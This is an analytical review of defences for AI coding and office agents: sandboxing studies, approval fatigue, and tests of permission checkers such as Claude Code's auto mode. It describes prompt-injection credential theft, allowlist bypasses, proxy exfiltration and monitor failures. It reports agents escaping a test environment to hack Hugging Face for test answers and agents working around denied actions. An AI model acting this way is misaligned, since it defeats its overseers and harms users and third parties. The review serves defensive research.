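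Researchers can have a legitimate reason for testing a narrow set of cases. *SecInfer* (2025) tested its defence on only two attack goals from AgentDojo's chat environment because its models did poorly in the other environments. But pairing two goals with 21 user tasks gives only 42 cases, so even if every attack failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 7%.

Failed runs are harder to handle because both counting and excluding them can mislead. If an agent produces unusable output in 40 of 100 cases and follows the attacker in 12, its attack success rate is 12% of all cases or 20% of the valid ones. The first rate makes a broken agent look safe. The second may cover different cases for the defended and undefended agents. Zhan and colleagues report both rates.

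Results can also depend heavily on the model. In Agent Security Bench, one defence marks off the user's request with special symbols and tells the model to follow only what is inside them. It cut the success rate of indirect injections from 59% to 24% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on GPT-4o the rate rose from 62% to 67%. The average over 13 models fell by only 3 percentage points. Testing only on GPT-3.5 Turbo could have made the defence look strong.

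Detectors that learn from examples need to be tested on attacks that differ from those in training. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, used attacks from a public contest that ran in two phases. They trained a classifier to predict which emails would get past the contest's defences, and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. It scored 0.82 when they split the data randomly between training and testing, but 0.46 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, as a developer facing new attacks would have to.

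Hashmi and colleagues also tested a detector on harmless texts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". It wrongly flagged 65% of them. After they added similar texts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%. The lower figure comes from the same collection of texts, so it may not carry over to other harmless emails.

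## Command execution: sandboxes and resource limits

Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands, the typed commands programmers use to operate a computer. This tool lets an agent do almost anything its user's account can do on that machine, such as delete files, read saved passwords or contact any server on the internet. Because dangerous commands can be written in too many ways to list in advance, developers can use a sandbox, which limits what any command can affect.

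Sandboxes are older than AI agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes them as a way to run software from unknown developers or dubious websites with little risk to the rest of the system.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox restricts file access by exposing only part of the file system. If the agent can reach only the project folder, a command to read the user's saved passwords fails because that file doesn't exist inside the sandbox. Permissions can also vary by folder. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described three settings for Cowork, its desktop agent for office work: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting.

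The safest starting point for network access is to block every destination and then allow a few. Traffic goes through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against the list of allowed ones. The proxy can also keep passwords and access keys out of the sandbox. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests sandboxing tools, describes Deno Sandbox, a product that gives the agent's code only a placeholder for each key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request leaves for an approved service, so planted instructions can't make the agent reveal the key.

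Quotas limit how much processor time, memory and storage a sandboxed program can use, so a runaway program uses up its own quota and the user's computer keeps working. Linux sets these quotas with control groups, and its namespaces give a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*). Each Deno sandbox can have up to 4 GB of memory, 10 GB of temporary storage and 30 minutes per session.

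Rate limits cap how many requests an agent can send in a given time, which mostly protects other people's services. He et al. include them in their sandbox design but tested only the limits on the agent's own machine.

### Containers, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines

The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to use files, memory and the network. If a sandbox shares the host's kernel, a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape.

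| Type | What it shares with the host | Where Anthropic uses it | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, the installed programs and whichever files the rules allow | Claude Code, on the user's own computer | Very little |
| Container | The kernel, but not the file system | Code that the claude.ai chatbot runs on Anthropic's servers | Starting the container |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, and any folders the user chooses to share | Cowork | Starting a whole operating system |

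A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between machines. Small virtual machines such as Firecracker's leave out most of the simulated devices, so they start faster and have fewer devices to attack. Some containers also have extra protection, such as Anthropic's, which use gVisor to handle most of a program's requests and pass few to the host's kernel.

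Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, but if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond at all. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened in the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

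A sandbox can also make an agent more convenient. Claude Code's sandbox cut its requests for permission to run commands by 84%, because sandboxed commands didn't need approval. However, a program outside the sandbox decides which commands to confine, so a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can still get a command to run unconfined.

### The BashAgent experiment

In 2024, He and colleagues ran an early test of sandboxing for agents. They built BashAgent, which used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to turn requests into shell commands, and gave it 95 harmful tasks. One version of the agent had full access to its machine, while the other ran in a Docker container.

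| Property under attack | Harmful tasks | Tasks for which the model wrote attack commands | Tasks in which the commands worked on the unprotected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 25 | 25 | 24 (96%) |
| Integrity | 35 | 35 | 30 (86%) |
| Availability | 35 | 30 | 22 (63%) |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 76 (80%) |

None of the 90 attacks succeeded against the version in the container. Only 76 of them are evidence that the container works, because the other 14 also failed without any defence. With no successes in 76 attacks, the container's true failure rate could still be nearly 4%.

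In the experiment, the model's safety training did little to stop it from carrying out harmful requests, and a suitably configured container kept the damage away from the host. This doesn't show that containers in general would do as well, because He and colleagues describe their settings only as "appropriate" and the tasks didn't require the model to look for a way out of the container. They also ran no ordinary tasks, so they didn't measure whether the container made the model less useful.

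These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because gpt-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and later models are better both at refusing harmful requests and at attacking computer systems. But better refusals don't remove the case for limiting the agent's environment. In February 2026, as part of a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues, based on how sandboxes work rather than on a measured result, that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user and so didn't look suspicious.

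### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested agents that people install. OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer, connects to their messaging accounts and can add "skills", which are packages of instructions and programs that strangers may have written. It has no sandbox by default. IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw that prioritises security and runs many of its tools in sandboxes. Nanobot has a deliberately small code base and an optional sandbox, which the researchers turned on. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an entire OpenClaw agent inside a container.

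Pirch and colleagues ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to the same saved state before every test. Monitoring software in the machine's kernel recorded whether the forbidden event, such as a change to a protected file, happened. The attacker was either someone who could send the agent messages or the author of a skill the agent had installed. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

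None of the four agents withstood every attack. The table gives the number that succeeded out of those that applied to each agent.

| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and programs run | 2/2 | 0/1 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5/5 | 3/3 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Sandbox protection of the agent's code, settings and passwords | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |
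| Limits on outgoing messages and web requests | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Protection of logs | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 2/2 |
| Total | 16/16 | 7/12 | 7/15 | 11/16 |

The agents with sandboxes did much better on the five attacks that sandboxes should stop. The two exceptions were an attack that changed IronClaw's settings and one that extracted NemoClaw's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes in otherwise effective sandboxes.

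Yet 10 of the other 11 attacks succeeded against NemoClaw, even though the whole agent was in a container. Many of them didn't need to reach the host. For example, when two users share an agent, their conversations and secrets are in the same container, so one user can ask the agent for the other's secret without having to escape it. All four agents revealed such secrets and could also be used to message strangers through the agent's own account.

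It is hard to tell from these results how much of the difference between agents is due to their sandboxes, because Pirch and colleagues compared different agents rather than the same agent with its sandbox on and off. IronClaw also lacks some of the features that the attacks exploit. The choice of model matters too, and the main results used an open-weight Qwen model. When Pirch and colleagues ran the same 16 attacks on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 5 succeeded, and none of those tested the sandbox. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox, thus did as well against the sandbox attacks as the best sandboxed agent had with Qwen. Pirch and colleagues didn't adapt the attack texts to GPT-5.5, so a more persistent attacker might have done better. They also didn't measure how well the agents did ordinary work.

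### Turning the restrictions on and off

Zhu, Huang and colleagues made the missing comparison in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (October 2026). They studied harnesses, the software around a coding agent's model that runs its tool calls and decides which ones to allow. They first looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses, using documentation and, where possible, source code. Of the 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and they couldn't settle the other 112. In 109 of the 205, the mechanism is off until the user turns it on.

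They then tested nine mechanisms in six harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Every harness ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so that differences between models wouldn't affect the comparison. The benchmark has 23 programming tasks, each with an attack hidden in material the agent comes across while working, such as project documentation. Each combination of task, harness and setting ran ten times, each time in a fresh container, for a total of 2,500 runs.

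Separate checks recorded whether the agent had done parts of the user's task and whether parts of the attack had taken effect. The percentages below are shares of those checks, not of whole tasks.

| Restriction | Harnesses compared | Attack checks: off → on | User-task checks: off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking network access | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
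| Limiting which files the agent can use | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Allowing only listed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Forbidding listed commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |

The restrictions were tested on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. Most rows also rest on very few tasks. For example, the 240 attack checks for network access in each setting come from only two tasks, so they are far from 240 independent cases.

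Blocking the network stopped nearly every attack, but the agents no longer passed about a quarter of the user-task checks. Of those 162 checks, 161 required a connection. In one task, the agent had to install a software package from an online registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. With the network blocked, Claude Code couldn't install the package, so both the attack and part of the task failed. Allowing connections only to the registry might have let the agent install the package while still stopping the attack. Similarly, in read-only mode, 347 of the 367 checks that the agents no longer passed were for changes the user had requested.

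The effect of file restrictions varied widely between harnesses. They cut successful attack checks from 40 of 40 to none in Codex CLI and from 36 of 40 to none in another harness, gptme. In Claude Code, 39 of 40 succeeded whether the restrictions were on or off. A developer who relied on the average would expect file restrictions to stop about half of the attacks, which didn't happen in any of the harnesses.

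Lists of allowed commands took little effort to set up but were easy to get around. In one run, the harness blocked a harmful program, so the agent started it through another program that was on the list. The agent didn't need the harmful program, since it finished the same task without it in another run. Willison discusses a similar failure in an agent made by the data company Snowflake and says he doesn't trust such lists at all. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and to restrict the process with a sandbox.

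Forbidding particular commands slightly improved the user-task results. Every run in the benchmark included an attack, and with no restriction, some agents followed the planted instructions and put a secret signing key into their reports, which spoiled the reports as well as exposing the key. The gain therefore reflects better performance under attack. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure clean utility (performance without an attack), so a developer can't tell from the table how much a restriction would reduce it.

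They also tested a mode that skips permission requests, which raised successful attack checks from 29% to 96%.

### Limits of sandboxing

A sandbox has to keep some routes open for the agent to be useful, and data can leave through them. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could get the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to accept only requests made with the user's own session, and it recommends treating each approved address as permission to use everything available there.

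CoSAI, an industry coalition, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In one of its examples, an agent had permission to use a reservation service, but nothing limited whose reservations it could act on. A banking agent has the same problem. A sandbox that lets it reach the bank to make the user's payment also lets it pay a fraudster.

Another weakness is that software outside the sandbox may trust what the agent produces inside it. The company Pillar Security found that a coding agent could, without leaving the sandbox, write a file that a trusted program on the host later acted on (discussed in Miner, 2026, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*). Programs that use an agent's files need to treat them as untrusted.

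Configuration can fail even if the isolation technology is sound. Three vulnerabilities in Claude Code arose because it read a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic reports that the established components of its sandboxes have been dependable, and that the proxy it wrote itself was the part that failed. This suggests that developers should use well-tested isolation software and focus their review on what they add to it.

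### Does sandboxing suffice?

Two disclosures in July 2026 made this question more urgent. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations, because a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

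The Anthropic incidents are evidence more about configuration than about the strength of sandboxes, because the boundary everyone relied on wasn't there. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, takes a similar view of the OpenAI incident. He thinks an open model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes.

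Better sandboxes may be hard to find, though. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in cybersecurity, repeatedly defeated an ordinary virtual machine. Trail of Bits blames such machines' many features, because even a simulated display gives an attacker something to exploit. The risk is lower for a developer whose agent only reads invoices than for one testing a model's hacking skills, but ordinary agents will presumably gain similar skills over time.

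The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in shared storage, and that these instructions changed what the other agents did. Stronger sandboxes wouldn't solve this problem. In the same passage, which Willison quotes, Green argues that email, Slack and shared documents could play the same role for people's personal agents, which would let a malicious instruction spread from one agent to the next like a computer worm. He also suggests that the known incidents may be only a small fraction of the total, and he criticises OpenAI for its slow response, because an internal team noticed suspicious activity in late May but the company didn't act until early July.

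Green says nobody has yet seen self-replicating instructions of this kind outside a test. But if his argument is right, giving each agent its own sandbox is not enough, because the instructions would spread through the messages and documents the agents need for their work.

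## Unsafe tool calls: human approval and automated permission checks

A sandbox can't distinguish payments the user wants from those they don't, so the user or another model has to check individual tool calls. The user knows what they meant, but the model has to infer it.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows the user an action the agent proposes and waits for a yes or no. By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users therefore couldn't start a long task and leave it running unattended.

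Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading, because if one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is slightly better evidence of inattention, although users may disagree with plans more often.

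Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Reading more carefully wouldn't always help, because some prompts give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

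*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But these people were reviewing finished code, and users may respond differently to a command that is about to run.

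Some users also change how they supervise agents rather than stop supervising them. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), usage data show that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, has a second model review actions in the user's place. Anthropic calls this model a classifier. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Each action goes through these steps:

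1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let dangerous commands skip the checker.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. Edits to certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the checker instead.
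3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands and web requests. In the first stage, the checker gives a one-token answer, block or allow, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the checker considers the same input again, but this time it reasons before answering.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

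The checker has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or weakening security settings. It also has to judge whether the user authorised the action, and it is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user's messages cover it. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The checker should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

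The checker bases this judgement on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's prose or the results of its tools, which prevents the agent from persuading it to approve something and keeps instructions planted in a file or web page from reaching it directly. When Anthropic added the prose and tool results back, the checker did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

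The disadvantage is that the checker often can't tell where an argument came from. If it were guarding the banking agent, it would see the agent open the bill and then send money to an account, but not the account number on the bill. It therefore couldn't tell whether the number the agent used was correct, planted by an attacker or made up by the model.

| Design choice | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
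| Reading and project edits skip the checker | Routine coding isn't delayed, and the user can review edits later through version control | An edit to a file that controls a live system goes unchecked |
| The checker doesn't see the agent's prose | The agent can't talk the checker into approval | Honest explanations are missing too |
| The checker doesn't see tool results | Planted text can't influence the checker directly | The checker may not know who owns the thing an action affects |
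| A second stage reviews what the first flags | Few false blocks, and most actions need only the quick first stage | The second stage approves some dangerous actions that the first had caught |
| The agent continues after a refusal | A false block usually costs one retry | The agent may pursue the same unwanted aim by another route |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that agents looked for alternatives after being denied permission. This already bothers some users, who can experience it as overreach if they objected to the purpose of the action and not just to the particular permission.

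### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

| | False-block rate, real calls | Miss rate, real overreach | Miss rate, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
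| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false blocks and increases misses. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 in every 10,000 calls were dangerous, the second stage would let through about one more of them and prevent about 800 false blocks. A developer facing 800 extra false blocks might well turn the checker off. But if the agent can delete a production database, one extra miss could matter more than all the false blocks.

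The 17% is very uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions. Wilson's formula gives the 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* = 1.96. With *p* = 9/52 = 0.173, this is (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, or 9.4% to 29.7%. The checker might therefore miss one overreaching action in eleven or nearly one in three. The 6.6% is harder to interpret, because three misses in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.

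The interval covers only chance variation, and the true miss rate might be higher for two reasons. Anthropic tuned the first stage and compared alternative designs on the same set of overreaching actions, so the checker may fit those cases better than new ones. The set also contains only actions that someone noticed, which are probably easier to recognise than those that went unnoticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. When one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code), the checker treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a repository's history. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the checker's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concludes that auto mode is much better than having no checks,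 but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

OpenAI's Codex uses its sandbox to reduce the number of actions that need review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that actions inside the sandbox run freely, and a separate agent reviews only those that have to leave it. In their illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

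The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, missing about 10%. This miss rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real incidents. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic published four further tests when it made auto mode the default. In the largest, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The checker judged the same commands.

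| | Checker blocked | Checker approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the checker caught 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the checker. The share the testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

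This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands among routine prompts, but the 13.6% may not apply to developers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may not have recognised a strange command in an unfamiliar environment. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful. The 89% is probably too optimistic for subtler cases, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the checker's most common errors concern consent. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the checker's 1,053 decisions are far from independent.

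The second test compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm (a score of at least 7) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Unlike the experiment with testers, this comparison didn't assign people to a mode, so they may have chosen manual approval when a mistake would do more harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who uses auto mode for everyday work but checks each tool call by hand when the agent works on production systems. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two modes were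 equally safe. The grading model could also have made mistakes, and Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor a comparison with human graders.

For the third test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the checker mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved checker caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

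Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That average includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the checker, so the unseen set is better evidence. If the original miss rate on that set was also 12%, the changes would bring it to about 8%, which still suggests that the improvement carried over to new attacks.

The fourth test was for indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex, using attacks it had optimised against an older Claude model.

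| Agent model | Attack success without the checker | Attack success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is very weak evidence about auto mode, because these Claude models already resisted almost every attack without it. Their 0.09% attack success rate without auto mode is about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models, which is all the checker could have prevented. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample size, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 4%, not the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give. Later in August, an outside researcher reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four out of five attempts (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

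The Codex result is more informative about checkers in general. GPT-5.6 Sol was vulnerable to about 137 of the 720 attempts without its reviewer and 42 with it, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of those 137. The result is weak evidence about which company's product is safer, because the attacks used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without either company's own browser safeguards. OpenAI also updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

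Anthropic chose these measures, paid for much of the testing and was promoting the product. The experiment with testers and Apollo's unseen attacks are the most convincing, because their designs left Anthropic less room to influence the results. The results of the four tests don't include how often the checker blocked harmless actions. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included at least one refusal, and takes this as a sign that the checker is useful. But the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct.

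### Why a stress test found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently in spring 2026 and found that it missed 81% of dangerous actions (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 requests for four operations tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many things they could refer to and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, one of the clearest requests named a single job to cancel, while a vaguer one might mention a range of ticket numbers that also matched other people's jobs.

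Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in containers with simulated tools. Ji and colleagues then had a second model label each action that changed something, using a list of what the agent was allowed to touch in each task. A person who labelled 50 of the actions agreed with the second model on 44. Correcting all six disputed labels would have changed the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

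| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115/142 (81.0%) | 22/111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions the checker reviewed | 64/91 (70.3%) | 22/69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits it never saw | 51/51 (100%) | 0/42 (0%) |

File edits explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder, 51 of the dangerous actions never reached the checker. In the file-clearing task, for instance, the agent often couldn't find the expected command, so it edited the file that listed the stored objects. That task accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the overall miss rate would be 64%. The simulated setup probably made such edits more common than in ordinary projects, but many real projects keep files that control live systems, and edits to those would also bypass the checker.

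The rest of the gap comes mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected overreaching actions that somebody had noticed in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, for example two jobs with almost the same name. They say that the two rates aren't comparable, and that theirs shouldn't be used to predict performance in everyday use.

Auto mode helped only slightly on these tasks overall. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely, compared with 29.7% when it ran with permission checks turned off, a difference of about four tasks in 128. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the checker blocked unauthorised restarts in production.

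Ambiguous requests are a problem for the agent as well as the checker. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, tested Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode on harmless but incomplete instructions. The agent crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. The agents mostly guessed what the user meant and carried on. Auto mode may encourage this guessing, since Anthropic says it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

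### Stating what the user authorised

A checker can also miss an action because nobody told it the rule that the action breaks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), using the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent ran the 128 requests from Ji and colleagues and 244 attack cases from AgentDojo. Yang and colleagues recorded every action that went to a checker, then resubmitted the same actions without running them, changing one condition at a time. This separates the checker's judgement from the agent's behaviour.

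With the original requests, the checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions but also 37% of permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its decisions were also unstable. In three passes over the same 24 out-of-scope actions, it approved 13, 10 and 16.

A stronger checker model didn't solve the problem. In Codex, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. In Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request and the product treats a refusal as a block. The number of false blocks on 224 permitted actions from the AgentDojo cases rose from 23 to 134.

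Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the benchmark's answer key allowed only files belonging to that user, which the checker had no way to know. It is debatable whether approving such a deletion is the checker's error. The requests and answer key came from Ji and colleagues, so the same doubt applies to their 81%.

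Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify what the agent could change, for example only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and component.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate: original → with the added sentence | 67% → 8% | 92% → 20–26% | 80% → 20% |
| False-block rate: original → with the added sentence | 42% → 2% | 10% → 3% | 29% → 2% |
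| Tasks ending in the correct state: original → with the added sentence | 25% → 94% | 34% → 99% | 21% → 49% |

The first two rows use the same recorded actions, and the range for Codex covers two runs. A checker that blocks more dangerous actions usually also blocks more harmless ones, as Anthropic's two stages show. Here both kinds of error fell because the checkers had additional information. Of the six changes, only the drop in Codex's false blocks could plausibly be due to chance.

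The third row comes from rerunning the tasks from the beginning. With the added sentence, no agent proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. So the clearer request seems to have helped at least as much by guiding the agent as by guiding the checker.

The experiment also shows that checkers can miss forbidden actions when they don't see tool results. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Yang and colleagues used a common checking procedure with several models and found that, even with the rules stated, the checkers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. This is a substantial disadvantage for checkers that can't see these results, such as Claude Code's. But Yang and colleagues didn't put planted instructions into the checkers' input, so they measured the benefit of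 showing checkers tool results, but not the risk that such instructions would mislead them.

More information also isn't enough if the checker ignores it. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still approved 16, mostly because they looked small or reversible.

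The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Real users will forget things, and Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or mistaken statements. All the forbidden actions in the study also came from harmless requests, so it didn't test how well explicit rules protect against an attacker.

### Writing the rules down and keeping a few prompts

Writing a one-sentence rule for each request takes little work only if the user knows which boundary is likely to matter. By default, auto mode's checker trusts only the project folder and the repository's existing remote copies. Anthropic says the checker will block uploads to a company's own storage, for example, until someone adds that storage to the settings.

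Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the checker should block matching actions. But the checker rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule in the settings, which ordinary software enforces in every mode.

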